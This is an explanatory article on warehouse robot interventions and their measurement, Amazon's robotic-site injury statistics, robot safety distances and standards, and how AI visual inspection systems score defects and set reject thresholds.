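None of this shows how often robots at Tracy need help. Mohammed Khan, a senior manager there, estimated that one Robin arm does the sorting work of two to seven people, but neither account includes how often a Robin stops. Even one call for help per Proteus every ten hours would add up to 20 calls an hour across the site. Headcount doesn't show how often robots need help either, because Amazon attributes Tracy's growth from about 1,000 employees in 2023 to more than 3,000 mainly to rising demand. The company also says its advanced sites have about 30 per cent more maintenance, reliability and engineering jobs, which suggests that a good deal of work has moved from handling goods to looking after machines.

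Such work could grow quickly, since Amazon expected its fleet of robotic arms to more than double in 2026, according to Infobae.

### Help from a distance

A person elsewhere can resolve some exceptions through remote assistance, by telling the robot what to do or briefly steering it. Suppose an arm has to lift a transparent bottle out of a full crate, and its best grip has only an estimated 40 per cent chance of working. The arm stops and sends its camera image to an operator at a desk, who marks a better place to grip or moves the arm by remote control. The arm then continues by itself. Nobody has to walk to the robot, and one operator can help machines in several buildings.

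Remote assistance would do little for the storing arm, however. Dropped items made up 78 per cent of its defects, and someone has to pick them up. A remote operator might correct an overhanging item or a badly closed band, but these were at most 17 per cent of defects. Remote assistance is most useful before a mistake, when the robot detects its own uncertainty and can still wait for help.

Recognising when a robot needs help is a technical problem in its own right. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a method called Ask Before You Act, in which a robot asks for help when the model that generates its movements is uncertain. Engineers have to decide how uncertain the model must be before the robot asks. Suppose that with a cautious setting the robot asks for help on 15 of every 100 picks and makes one mistake on the rest, while with a bolder setting it asks on four and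 makes five mistakes. The bolder setting gives a lower intervention rate but may well cause more work. For this reason the paper recommends that researchers publish the intervention rate along with how the robot detects trouble and how they calibrated that detection.

Operators' corrections can also serve as training data. In laboratory tests of *ARMADA* (2025), a system that detects failures and lets people share control of several robots, the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for an older method, Sirius. ARMADA needed more help than Sirius at the start, which may explain part of its larger improvement.

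Human help can also make a robot look more capable than it is. In *Mulligan* (2026), another laboratory study, robots and people together completed 98 per cent of 1,009 attempts at three tasks, including threading a nut. An operator watched every attempt, ready to take over. The robots' own success rates were low at first, but they generally needed less help as they learned. A company could truthfully advertise a 98 per cent completion rate for such a system even though each robot occupied one person full-time.

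### What other operators publish

Even where figures exist, they may measure different things. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* defines the intervention rate as the average share of time steps in which an intervention is under way. *Mulligan* uses a similar measure, the share of video frames in which a person controls the robot. Factories usually count interventions per shift. Over a ten-hour shift, one 20-minute stop counts as one intervention and takes up 3.3 per cent of the time. Twenty 20-second corrections take up only 1.1 per cent, but they could keep a worker from doing anything else. Planning staffing therefore requires both the number of interventions and their duration.

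The best-known target for a humanoid robot comes from a BMW car factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the American company Figure tested its Figure 02 in 2025. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them, three at a time, in a welding fixture. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* defines an intervention as any time a person has to pause or reset the robot, and gives a goal of zero per shift. The two other goals, according to Assembly Magazine, were to complete a cycle in 84 seconds and to place 99 per cent of the parts successfully each shift.

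These were goals, and the published totals show only part of what the robot achieved. BMW Group reports that it handled more than 90,000 components in around 1,250 operating hours, during ten-hour shifts. At three parts per load, that is about 30,000 loads, or one every 150 seconds, against a target of 84 seconds. The robot may have spent the extra time waiting for the production line, or stopped for repairs or human help. heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* mentions only a few hardware failures but says the forearm was vulnerable to heat, which led to a redesign of its electronics.

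At that pace the robot made about 240 loads in a shift, so a 99 per cent success rate would allow two bad loads. The robot could still meet the goal of zero interventions if a worker straightened the parts without pausing or resetting it. Under Figure's definition, that would not be an intervention, although it would take up the worker's time.

Other operators also tend to publish totals. DHL announced in 2024 that it had passed 500 million picks with Locus Robotics robots at 35 sites, according to ITPro, and Agility reports totes and operating hours for Digit. There appears to be no public figure for the actual intervention rate of these robots, or of Figure's at BMW. Amazon's storing study comes closest, but it counts defects per attempt and leaves out the stops that need a technician.

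## Do warehouse robots make work safer?

A warehouse robot can hit or trap a worker, which may break a bone or kill. It can also contribute to gradual injury, when a worker keeps up with it by repeating the same few movements for months and eventually injures a wrist or shoulder. Robots that take over lifting and walking remove some hazards, but they may increase the strain on the remaining workers. The most careful study of the question, which looked at Amazon, found evidence of both effects.

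### What the Amazon study found

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared Amazon warehouses that use robots with traditional ones. The robotic sites had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones. The study counted an injury as severe if the worker missed days of work, so a sprain that led only to light duty, such as a temporary job with less lifting, was non-severe.

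The working-paper version used yearly records from 141 warehouses between 2016 and 2020. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) gives the sample as more than 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019. Either way, the data are older than Proteus and Vulcan, so the comparison mostly covers robots that bring shelves to a person at a workstation.

Whether robots raise the total number of injuries depends on the mix. If a traditional warehouse has *S* severe and *N* non-severe injuries, then

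change in total = 0.77 × N − 0.40 × S.

The total number of injuries rises if more than about a third of the original injuries were non-severe. Across Amazon's US operations in 2020, 60 per cent were non-severe. With that mix, for every 100 injuries at a traditional site, a robotic site would have 24 severe and 106 non-severe ones, or 130 in all. This estimate is rough because the company-wide mix already includes robotic sites.

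### Why strain injuries might rise

The proposed cause is faster, more repetitive work. Pickers in a traditional warehouse walk from shelf to shelf, which is tiring but rests their arms. When robots bring the shelves to them, they reach for items without that break. Carrier Management (2020), summarising an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, reported that pickers were expected to handle about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones.

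Workers' accounts are similar. *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (George Mason University, 2025) summarises thousands of online posts that the researchers read. People at robotic sites described the job as "not physically exhausting", but some reported targets two to three times as high as at other sites, and work so repetitive that they burned out or "zoned out". Nobody has independently verified these posts.

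A faster pace can also make work look safer when injuries are counted per item handled, even as each worker's risk rises. If non-severe injuries per worker rise by 77 per cent while each worker handles twice as many items, injuries per item fall by about 11 per cent.

To test the explanation, Burtch and colleagues looked at busy periods such as Prime Day and Black Friday. They asked whether sprains and strains rose more than cuts, bruises and fractures, and whether this gap grew more at robotic sites than at traditional ones. For example, suppose strains in a busy week rise from 10 to 18 at robotic sites and from 10 to 13 at traditional ones, while other injuries rise by one at both. The extra rise in strains at robotic sites is

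(8 − 1) − (3 − 1) = 5.

Strains did rise more at the robotic sites. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of warehouses, because subtracting quiet weeks from busy ones removes the effect of differences present in both, such as a newer building or more thorough record-keeping. It doesn't remove differences that appear only in busy weeks. If robotic sites took on more inexperienced temporary staff for Prime Day, for instance, strains might rise there even without a faster pace. Burtch and colleagues attribute the increase "at least partially" to pace.

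Amazon also chose which warehouses received robots, so those sites may differ from the others in size, age or the goods they store. If robotic sites also have more light-duty jobs, an injured worker may stay at work instead of going home, and the same sprain would be recorded as non-severe rather than severe. But in the example of 100 injuries, this could explain at most 16 of the 46 extra non-severe cases, because severe cases fell by only 16.

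### Why the union's and Amazon's figures differ

Earlier comparisons seem to contradict the fall in severe injuries. According to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020), Reveal found injury rates 50 per cent higher at Amazon sites with robots. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US labour unions, counted 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, over 54 per cent more than at other Amazon sites. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites that figure and Reveal's finding that the serious injury rate at Amazon's Tracy warehouse nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived.

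Much of the contradiction comes from how the studies define "serious" injuries. The union coalition includes light-duty cases, whereas Burtch and colleagues count them as non-severe. If lost-time cases fall by 40 per cent and light-duty cases rise by 77 per cent, serious injuries as the coalition counts them rise by about a quarter, given Amazon's 2020 mix of the two. The definition therefore explains why one study reports a fall and the other a rise, but it accounts for only about half of the 54 per cent. The rest presumably reflects differences in sites, years and methods.

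Newer figures exist for Amazon as a whole. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) calculated these US rates from the records that Amazon sends to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency:

| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
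| Light duty | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Other | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 6.6 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

Lost-time injuries more than halved while light-duty injuries rose by about a third, which resembles the pattern in the robot study. But light-duty injuries were unusually low in 2020, the starting year, and hardly changed from 2021 onward. The figures also include delivery stations and don't separate robotic sites from others, so they can't show that robots caused either trend.

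Light duty can also last a long time. Amazon's workers spent 1.69 million days on it in 2024, or about 46 days for every injury that led to lost time or light duty.

Amazon reports a larger improvement. Its worldwide rate of recordable injuries (those needing more than basic first aid) fell by 43 per cent between 2019 and 2025, and its lost-time rate fell by 70 per cent. These figures start a year earlier than the coalition's, end a year later and include other countries. In US warehousing, the recordable rate fell by a further 16 per cent in 2025, but the lost-time rate did not change. Part of the fall may reflect a wider trend, since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025* reports a third yearly decline across private industry. Amazon says that strains and sprains still make up more than half of its recordable injuries,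 and that robots such as Robin, Cardinal and Proteus reduce them by taking over lifting and pushing. It gives no separate injury rate for the sites that use these robots.

The comparison with other companies is also disputed. The coalition found 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's warehouses in 2024, compared with 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. Amazon prefers to use the average for warehouses that employ at least 1,000 people, but by the coalition's count Amazon employs 79 per cent of the workers in that group, so its own injury rate largely determines the average. The coalition's benchmark is fairer for judging Amazon as an employer, but it is little help in judging the effect of robots, because Amazon differs from its competitors in many other ways.

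Amazon also rejects the claim that speed causes injuries. In response to a US Senate investigation, it argued that if this were true, injuries would rise with productivity. But injuries can fall even as work speeds up if a company also improves its equipment and training, so the overall trend can't settle the matter. According to the coalition's summary of the Senate report, injury rates fell sharply in 2020 when Amazon eased production pressure to make room for Covid measures. An internal team then recommended reducing the pressure permanently, but managers mostly declined. The drop in injuries is more informative than the overall trend because it came with a change in pace at the same sites, but it is only suggestive, since Covid also changed much else in the warehouses.

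Regulators are now examining the pace of work itself. In November 2026, New York's labour department opened an investigation at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, where about 6,000 people work (Irizarry Aponte, *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse*). One worker there wrote that supervisors had asked for 150 units an hour while managers privately called 250 the "new normal". Amazon says it complies with the law and doesn't use fixed quotas.

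### When a machine hits or traps someone

Most recorded robot accidents happen in factories. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which an operator was injured during a robot-related task. Manufacturing accounted for 355 of them, and services and construction for the other 14. Factories also had 89 per cent of the robots, so the low number of accidents elsewhere doesn't mean robots in other workplaces are harmless.

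Stationary robots in the United States have often caused severe finger injuries, including amputations, typically by pinching or pinning the hand, according to analyses of OSHA data cited in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*. OSHA's severe injury reports cover only amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions, and *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* notes that they come from only 32 of 54 states and territories. A government audit in 2018 estimated that half of all severe accidents go unreported, according to Texas Public Radio's *Workplace amputations are on the rise* (2026). A strained shoulder would normally not appear in these reports, so they can't be used to compare injuries from robot collisions with strain injuries.

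Studies of manufacturing as a whole disagree about how robots affect safety. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) reviews research that found fewer work injuries after robots arrived in the United States and Germany, and fewer compensation claims in South Korea, especially for permanent disability. In Norway, however, Umblijs and Østbakken found more doctor-certified sick leave. Muscle and joint problems rose mainly among workers doing routine manual jobs, while injuries rose mainly among technical maintenance staff.

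### Why clearing a fault is dangerous

The Norwegian finding about maintenance staff is plausible because fixing a fault brings people close to machines that normally run without them. Accident counts don't separate accidents during this work from those during normal running, but individual cases show how it can go wrong. Kairos Magazine's *The Unseen Plight of Amazon Warehouse Workers* (2018) describes the death of Ronald Smith, a temporary worker at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, in 2013. He was trying to clear an object that was blocking a conveyor belt when the machine caught his arm and dragged him through a gap six inches wide. The machine was a conveyor, not a robot, but people also clear jams around robots.

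Training does not remove the danger. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes the 1984 death of a die-casting operator with 15 years of experience who was trapped between the back of an industrial robot and a steel safety bar. He had completed a week of robotics training three weeks earlier.

Reducing the number of interventions may not reduce the number of injuries, because the remaining interventions can be riskier:

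expected injuries = interventions × risk of injury in each

Suppose workers intervene 100 times a shift, mostly to pick up dropped items from an open floor, with a one-in-a-million chance of injury each time. Better software cuts this to ten interventions, but all ten are to clear jams inside the machine, each with a one-in-50,000 chance of injury. The expected number of injuries per shift doubles, from 0.0001 to 0.0002, even though workers intervene 90 per cent less often.

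The numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect the risk to rise. Engineers tend to automate the easy cases first, which leaves the harder ones to people. Someone who clears a certain jam twice a year may forget which part is under tension or could start moving once the jam is gone. If the stoppage is holding up forty robots, the worker is also under pressure to hurry. A warehouse operator can reduce the danger by requiring workers to cut and lock the power before they reach in, but this takes time, and a worker who expects a ten-second job may be tempted to skip it.

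### Keeping safety separate from the learned software

A model that chooses grips or routes can be wrong in ways that nobody foresaw, so engineers usually use a separate, much simpler system to prevent collisions. The model can output any movement command, but the safety system can limit the robot's speed, or cut the power and apply the brakes, and the model can't override it.

The simplest protection is a guarded cell, a fenced area with a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. Many of Amazon's mobile robots work in restricted areas like this. A robot that shares the floor with people needs sensors instead, often a laser scanner that checks a zone around the machine. Anything in the zone triggers the same response, so the scanner doesn't have to recognise a person. This makes it easier to test than a camera model that has to distinguish a crouching worker from a stack of boxes.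 A certified safety sensor also has to detect its own faults, for example by comparing the outputs of two independent circuits and stopping the machine if they differ.

Emergency stop buttons are the last resort. People react slowly, so the buttons are more useful for preventing a second injury or freeing someone than for preventing a sudden first impact.

How far away the sensor must detect a person depends on how far the person and the robot can travel before the robot stands still:

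safe distance = walking speed × time to react and stop + distance the robot travels + margin

Take a person who walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, a common design value. If the sensor, controller and brakes together need half a second, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. If the robot travels another 0.3 metres and the engineer adds a margin of 0.2 metres, then

1.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres.

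A heavier load can make this distance too short. If the robot needs a full second and 0.6 metres to stop, the safe distance becomes 2.4 metres. An operator who puts heavier carts on the same robot without enlarging the zone has made it unsafe, even though its software and sensors still work as before. A larger zone also has a drawback, because the robot stops more often for people who are only passing by.

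### Standards and law

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part is for robot manufacturers, and its second is for the companies that build robots into a cell or production line, because a safe arm can still be dangerous if the installer puts it too close to a wall. The current edition, from 2025, also includes guidance on robots that work close to people, which ISO used to publish separately. Driverless trucks and carts have another standard, ISO 3691-4, which covers topics such as braking, detecting people and route layout.

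Standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the European Union, the binding rules are in the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that rely on machine learning and can change their own behaviour. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep learned software out of emergency braking.

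These sensors and fences don't protect a worker from having to pick 400 items an hour. The regulation touches on that harm, since the ergonomic principles that designers must consider include avoiding a work rate set by the machine. But this duty falls on the manufacturer, and the warehouse operator decides how many items a person should pick.

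## How does an AI inspection system decide that a product is good?

An AI inspection system scores a product's image for evidence of a defect and passes the product if the score is below a threshold. A "good" product is therefore one whose image showed too little evidence of a defect to reject it. Someone at the factory has to choose that threshold.

### From the camera to the reject gate

Lighting comes first, because software can't find a defect that the image doesn't show. Light from a low angle makes a scratch stand out, while diffuse light reduces reflections from shiny plastic. *Kaputt* (Höfer, Henning and colleagues, 2025), a study of damaged goods at Amazon, used photographs that the company's staff took from above in a station with side walls and LED panels that kept the light constant. Even in these images, a stripe on a CD case could be either a reflection or a crack.

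On a production line, a sensor usually detects the arriving part and triggers the camera. After the model scores the image, a controller operates the gate or air jet that removes rejected parts. Abagiu, Cojocaru and colleagues built such a system for a car manufacturer to replace inspection by eye (*Detecting Machining Defects inside Engine Piston Chamber with Computer Vision*, 2023). It also has a screen and controls for the operator and a link to the main production line. Its cameras and sensors came from an older system that the plant had retired.

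The system can score a defective part correctly and still fail to remove it. Suppose the belt moves at half a metre per second and the air jet is one metre beyond the camera, so the jet has to fire two seconds after the photograph. If it fires 0.2 seconds late, the belt has moved another ten centimetres, and the jet may hit the good part behind. That would cause both a false reject (a good product that the system removes as defective) and an escape (a defective product that gets through).

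The system should store the image, the score, the threshold and the action taken. If a customer later returns a defective part, engineers can check whether the defect was invisible in the image, the score was too low or the jet missed.

### Learning from labelled defects

One way to compute the score is to train a classifier on images that people have labelled "good" or "defective". The classifier is a neural network whose output, *p*, is an estimate of the probability that the image shows a defect. Training software measures how wrong each estimate is with a quantity called the loss:

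loss = −ln(p) if the product is defective

loss = −ln(1 − p) if it is good

For a defective product, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The software adjusts the network's internal values slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this over the whole set of images many times.

Höfer and colleagues trained several classifiers this way. Three people labelled each of about 100,000 images, and the majority vote decided the label. More than 29,000 images showed a defect, such as a tear, a dent or a spill. The best classifier started from a network already trained on general images, and the researchers tested it on items that were not in its training data.

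The classifier achieved an AUROC of 94.27 per cent, which is the probability that a randomly chosen defective item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of good items, the classifier caught only 59.36 per cent of defective ones. At a threshold where half of all rejections were wrong, it caught 97.69 per cent of defective items but, given the mix of items in the test, also rejected about 46 per cent of good ones.

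The classifier's main weakness is that it needs examples of defects, which are rare in a well-run factory. When Höfer and colleagues reduced the share of defective items in the training data to 1 per cent, the AUROC fell to 74.4. Even with the full data, the classifiers performed poorly on rare kinds of defect, such as spillages, and sometimes rejected good items whose printed design looked like damage.

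### Learning what good products look like

Anomaly detection gets around the shortage of defect examples by learning only from good products. It then scores how far a new product departs from them. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, a well-known method of this kind.

PatchCore passes images of good products through a network already trained on ordinary photographs. It describes each small patch of an image with a list of numbers, called a feature vector, taken from the network's middle layers. The last layers are less suitable because they lose local detail and are too specialised in recognising everyday objects. PatchCore also averages each patch's features with those of its neighbours, so a small shift in the product's position matters less.

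This produces a very large collection. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) used a version of PatchCore with 784 patches per image, so 200 to 300 good images gave about 200,000 vectors. PatchCore therefore keeps only a selection. It repeatedly adds the patch that is farthest from those already kept, which makes the selection more likely than a random sample to include unusual but acceptable features, such as a mould mark that appears on one good bottle cap in a hundred.

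To inspect a new product, PatchCore finds the closest stored patch for every patch in the image. The largest of these distances is the basis of the product's score:

score = max over new patches *x* of (min over stored patches *m* of ‖x − m‖)

Suppose each patch had only two numbers instead of hundreds, and the stored patches were (1, 1), (2, 1) and (5, 4). A new product has patches (1, 2) and (5, 7). The first is 1 away from its closest stored patch and the second is 3 away, so the score is 3. With a threshold of 2, the system rejects the product, and the position of the second patch shows an inspector where to look. The full method also raises the score if the closest stored patch is unusual.

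Keeping 1 per cent of the patches lowered the AUROC on a standard test only from 99.1 to 99.0 and cut the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds. That would still be too slow for a line that produces ten parts a second, unless several computers shared the work.

PatchCore's score depends on the single most unusual patch, so the method can detect a tiny defect in an otherwise perfect product, but a speck of dust can also trigger a rejection. It cannot distinguish defects from other visible changes, so even a harmless new label may raise the score. In the *Kaputt* study, where PatchCore had no more than three reference images per item, its AUROC was only 54.69, barely better than guessing. The anomaly detectors in the study reacted to new poses, backgrounds and packaging. PatchCore suits a factory that photographs the same part in the same position thousands of times, but is much less suitable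 for a warehouse that handles millions of different products.

### The threshold

Both methods produce a score, and neither determines where the threshold should be. Lowering the threshold reduces escapes but increases false rejects. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 parts, of which 200 are defective, and its system catches 98 per cent of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the good ones:

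| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 196 | 4 | 200 |
| Good | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,194 | 98,806 | 100,000 |

The system flags 1,194 parts, but only 196 of them, or 16 per cent, are defective. The other 998 are good parts flagged by mistake. They are only 1 per cent of all good parts, but they far outnumber the defective ones because good parts are so common. A pass is much more reliable, since only about one passed part in 25,000 is defective.

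This system makes the right decision for 98,998 of the 100,000 parts, so its maker could call it "99 per cent accurate". A system that passed every part would be 99.8 per cent accurate, because 99,800 of the parts are good, but it would let through all 200 defective ones. When defects are rare, accuracy mostly measures how often the system passes good parts, so a buyer needs separate figures for the share of defects caught and the share of good parts rejected.

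The proportion of defective items in a test also affects how many of the system's rejections are correct. In the *Kaputt* data, 28.6 per cent of the labelled items are defective, which is similar to other benchmarks. If the factory's parts had that defect rate, about 98 per cent of the same system's rejections would be correct, instead of 16 per cent.

To compare thresholds, a manufacturer can put a price on each kind of error:

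expected cost = false rejects × cost of each + escapes × cost of each

If a false reject wastes a 2-dollar part and an escape costs 200 dollars in returns and repairs, the errors of the system in the table cost 1,996 + 800 = 2,796 dollars. With a higher threshold, the system might catch only 90 per cent of defects but wrongly reject only 0.1 per cent of good parts. Its roughly 100 false rejects and 20 escapes would cost 4,200 dollars, even though accuracy would rise to 99.88 per cent. If an escape cost only 20 dollars, the higher threshold would be cheaper, at 600 dollars compared with 2,076. The two thresholds cost the same when an escape costs about 112 dollars.

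The same reasoning gives a rule for a single part. Let *p* be the probability that the part is defective, *R* the cost of a false reject and *E* the cost of an escape. Rejecting the part is cheaper if

p × E > (1 − p) × R, which is the same as p > R / (R + E).

If rejecting a good part costs 2 dollars and passing a defective one costs 200 dollars, the system should reject any part with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being defective.

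This rule works only if *p* is a true probability. A classifier trained on data with many defects tends to overestimate *p* on a line where defects are rare, and PatchCore's score is a distance, not a probability. In either case, engineers can test different thresholds on parts already known to be good or defective and choose the one with the lowest total cost at the factory's real defect rate.

### The review band

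A factory can also have people recheck doubtful parts. At one minute each, rechecking all 1,194 rejected parts would take about 20 hours and could recover the 998 good ones. It would miss the four escapes, which people can catch only by also checking some parts that the system would otherwise pass.

Two thresholds make this possible. The system passes parts below the lower one, rejects parts above the upper one and sends those in between, the review band, to a person. Let *c* be the cost of checking one part, and assume for now that the person is always right. Review is then cheaper than passing the part when p × E > c, and cheaper than rejecting it when (1 − p) × R > c. The band is therefore

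c / E < p < 1 − c / R.

If a check costs 50 cents, a person should check every part that has a 0.25 to 75 per cent chance of being defective. This range narrows as checks become more expensive and disappears above about 1.98 dollars per check, because errors made without checking then cost less on average than the check. Checking saves less than this calculation suggests because reviewers make mistakes.

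Even a carefully chosen threshold can perform unpredictably. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) set thresholds meant to reject at most 10 per cent of good images, and on average they rejected between 4.8 and 6.8 per cent. But one detector, with an average AUROC of 97.4 per cent, caught only 70.7 per cent of one type of defect. Over three runs with different random starting points, the share it caught ranged from 45.5 to 87.9 per cent, while the AUROC hardly changed. An engineer who retrained the detector and checked only the AUROC could fail to notice that it now misses many more defects.

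### Old tests and harder ones

For years, researchers compared anomaly detectors mainly on MVTec AD, a collection of 5,354 images in 15 categories, such as bottles, screws and leather. The best version of PatchCore reached an AUROC of 99.6 per cent. Another version misjudged 42 of the 1,725 test images, but Roth and colleagues counted these errors at the threshold that best balanced missed defects against false alarms. Finding that threshold requires knowing which products are defective, which a factory doesn't know in advance.

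A detector with a near-perfect AUROC can still miss defects. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retested a newer detector that rebuilds each image from a few typical patterns found in it and treats whatever it can't rebuild as suspicious. They matched its published AUROC of 99.7 per cent on MVTec AD. But with the threshold set two standard deviations above the average score for good images, the detector passed 36 per cent of the 250 images with the smallest defects as good. They used one threshold for all categories, so a factory that sets one for each product might do better.

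*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test because the best detectors' scores on the old one often differed by less than a percentage point. The new test has more than 8,000 images in eight categories, with transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and changes in lighting. MVTec, the machine-vision company that publishes the data, provides only images of good products for training, so every defect in the test is new to the detector. It also keeps the answers to part of the test secret so that researchers can't tune their methods to them.

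The detector that had scored 99.7 per cent on the old test scored 63.4 per cent on the public part of this one, even after Liang and Osorio Rivera had retrained it on the new products. It scored 46 per cent on plastic wall plugs, slightly worse than guessing. They did only one training run on the new products, but the 36-point drop is far larger than the variation they found between runs on the old data.

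Changed lighting explains only a small part of this drop. Even under regular lighting, the detector scored only 68.2 per cent, so most of the difficulty must come from the products and the defects. Underexposed images lowered the score by four points, while overexposed images made little difference.

Lighting matters more when a detector has to show where the defect is. The secret part of the test contains one set of images with the same lighting as the training data and another with the same scenes under a mixture of familiar and new lighting, as *SuperADD* (2026) explains. The scores below, called AU-PRO, measure how well a detector marks the area of each defect when it may wrongly mark no more than 5 per cent of the good pixels:

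| Detector | Image width in pixels | Familiar lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 256 | 28.8% | 26.0% |
| PatchCore | 512 | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| EfficientAD-S | 512 | 40.0% | 25.3% |
| INP-Former, default setting | 392 | 34.5% | 28.5% |

When the lighting changed, EfficientAD-S, a detector designed for speed, lost more than a third of its score. PatchCore lost less. Higher-resolution images raised PatchCore's score by more than the lighting change lowered it, probably because shrinking an image can erase a tiny defect. The comparison between detectors is rough because they differed in training and image size.

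Other changes in how a camera captures a product can make detection even less reliable. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) tested detectors on five products with "logical" defects, such as a missing or misplaced component. A specialised detector called CSAD reached an average AUROC of 97.7 per cent on clean images, but only 68.2 per cent on images captured under varied conditions. The paper's own method scored lower on clean images, at 93.2 per cent, but lost less than a point when conditions varied. A manufacturer that compared the two only on clean images would choose CSAD, which is more likely to fail when conditions on the production line change.

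### What the *Sensors* review measured

A review in the journal *Sensors* is a common source for the claim that AI inspection is more than 95 per cent accurate in factories. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *AI Quality Vision* says the review showed this accuracy "in live production environments". Blackthorn Vision's *AI in manufacturing*, a software supplier's guide, describes the review as a survey of more than fifty deployments.

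*Machine Learning-Powered Vision for Robotic Inspection in Manufacturing* (Patrashko and Gurau, 2026) reviews 51 research papers: 22 on general manufacturing, 18 on welding and 11 on 3D printing and similar processes. It reports that 77 per cent of implementations were prototypes or pilots and 23 per cent were in full industrial use. These percentages accompany the table of general manufacturing papers, so they probably mean that 17 of those 22 systems were prototypes or pilots and five were in full use.

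According to the review, accuracy "frequently exceeds 95%", and some systems reached 98 to 100 per cent in controlled environments. It defines overall accuracy as the share of samples that a model classifies correctly, so the figure combines false rejects and escapes. The individual papers use different measures on different products. The strongest example is a system for inspecting engine parts, with a reported accuracy of 99.9 per cent after four months of operation. Another paper reports 98 per cent for a system that processed just over 600 food items. In a study of drilled holes, the model was right about five of six datasets, which gives an accuracy of 83.33 per cent.

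Patrashko and Gurau warn that controlled lighting, an unrealistic mix of good and defective products, or a lack of testing at production scale may have biased these results. According to the paper that introduced *ISP-AD*, a dataset of screen-printed surfaces with real defects from a factory floor, most public datasets are skewed towards ideal images, which makes detectors look more useful than they are.

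Marketing claims need at least as much caution. IIoT World puts AI inspection at 99.2 per cent "detection accuracy", compared with 87 per cent for human inspectors at their best. If the 99.2 per cent is overall accuracy, it could be worse than passing every part. Blackthorn Vision lists 99.8 per cent among the figures that circulate in the industry. In the example of 100,000 parts, a system that passed every part would also be 99.8 per cent accurate. Blackthorn Vision advises manufacturers to measure false rejects as carefully as missed defects during a pilot.

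Such a pilot has to be large. To be 95 per cent confident that a system misses fewer than 2 per cent of defects, a manufacturer would have to see it catch about 150 defective parts without missing one. At 200 defects per 100,000 parts, that would take about 75,000 parts, and someone would also have to check the parts the system passed for missed defects. Testing on a collection of known defective parts is much quicker, but it can't show how the system handles kinds of defect that aren't in the collection.

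## What happens when people check fewer of an inspection system's decisions?

Factories that automate inspection usually still have people check the parts that the system rejects or scores as doubtful, but stop checking most of the parts it passes. These people can still catch false rejects, but defective parts that the system passes go on to the customer. A factory may ship more and more of them without its own figures getting worse.

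### Who still checks what

At BMW's plant in Dingolfing, Germany, people step in when software finds a mismatch. A camera photographs the model badge on a car, and software compares the image with the order. If the badge is missing, for example, the final inspection team gets a notification, according to BMW Group's 2019 release *Fast, efficient, reliable*. The release also describes AI in the press shop, where dust or oil on a newly formed metal part can look like a very fine crack. BMW aimed to eliminate false rejects there, which it calls pseudo-defects.

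Graser's *Artificial intelligence as a quality booster* describes a pilot at BMW's Regensburg plant in which software recommends tailored checks for about 1,400 vehicles. BMW Group explained in April 2025 that an app lists the checks in order and employees record what they find, by voice if they like. But if the software leaves a necessary check off the list, an employee who follows the list won't make it, and no rejected part will reveal the omission.

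TSMC's *Machine Learning for Quality Management* describes software that the Taiwanese chipmaker uses to classify defects in millions of images a day, far too many for people to check them all. One version runs inside the production equipment and isolates suspect material during processing. Another runs afterwards and holds entire production lots to prevent further losses. *AI quality control in manufacturing* (2025), a guide by the software company Xenoss, says TSMC combines this with human review, but doesn't explain which images people see.

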